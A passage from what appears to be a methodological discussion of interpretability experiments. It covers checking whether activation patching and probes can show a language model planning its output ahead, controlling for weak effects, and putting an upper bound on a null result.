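The rest of the written reasoning also remained in place. The model's preferred move had typically settled about halfway through, so the model could recover the original choice from a lot of earlier text. The researchers had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they couldn't check their method on a case with a known answer. They conclude only that the edits they tried didn't reliably control the move.

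The experiment on the market could include such a check. A researcher could train one small model to look up the first item directly from the goal, and another to find it through the intermediate item, as Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer appears to do on trees. If the method can't distinguish these two models, its results on a larger model mean little.

It would also help to check, using a probe trained on separate markets, that the patch changed what it was meant to change. In the layers after the patch, the probe should read "clock" instead of "lamp". That result wouldn't prove that the model uses what the probe reads, but if the probe still reads "lamp", the intervention has failed and the model's first word is not evidence for or against planning.

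The last word provides a better check of whether the patch works. If patching W from the bell prompt changes the last word to "bell" with the earlier text held fixed, the patch works and the model uses the representation. If the same kind of patch from the clock prompt then leaves the first word unchanged, this is good evidence that the model keeps the goal for later without using that representation to choose its first step. If neither word changes, the experiment can't distinguish implicit planning from a failed patch.

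The test with M held fixed also needs a clear total effect. If patching W raises the probability of "coin" by only 0.02, and holding M fixed reduces the rise to 0.01, the conclusion that half of the effect is direct is unreliable, because a little noise could change that share to none or all. The researcher should therefore set a minimum total effect in advance and calculate shares only above it.

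Finally, a null result should be reported with an upper limit on the true rate. If patching W never changes the first word in 100 independent markets, the true rate is probably below about 3%, the usual 95% limit for no successes in 100 attempts. This limit applies only to that patch at that site and strength, and doesn't rule out a plan that the model stores elsewhere.
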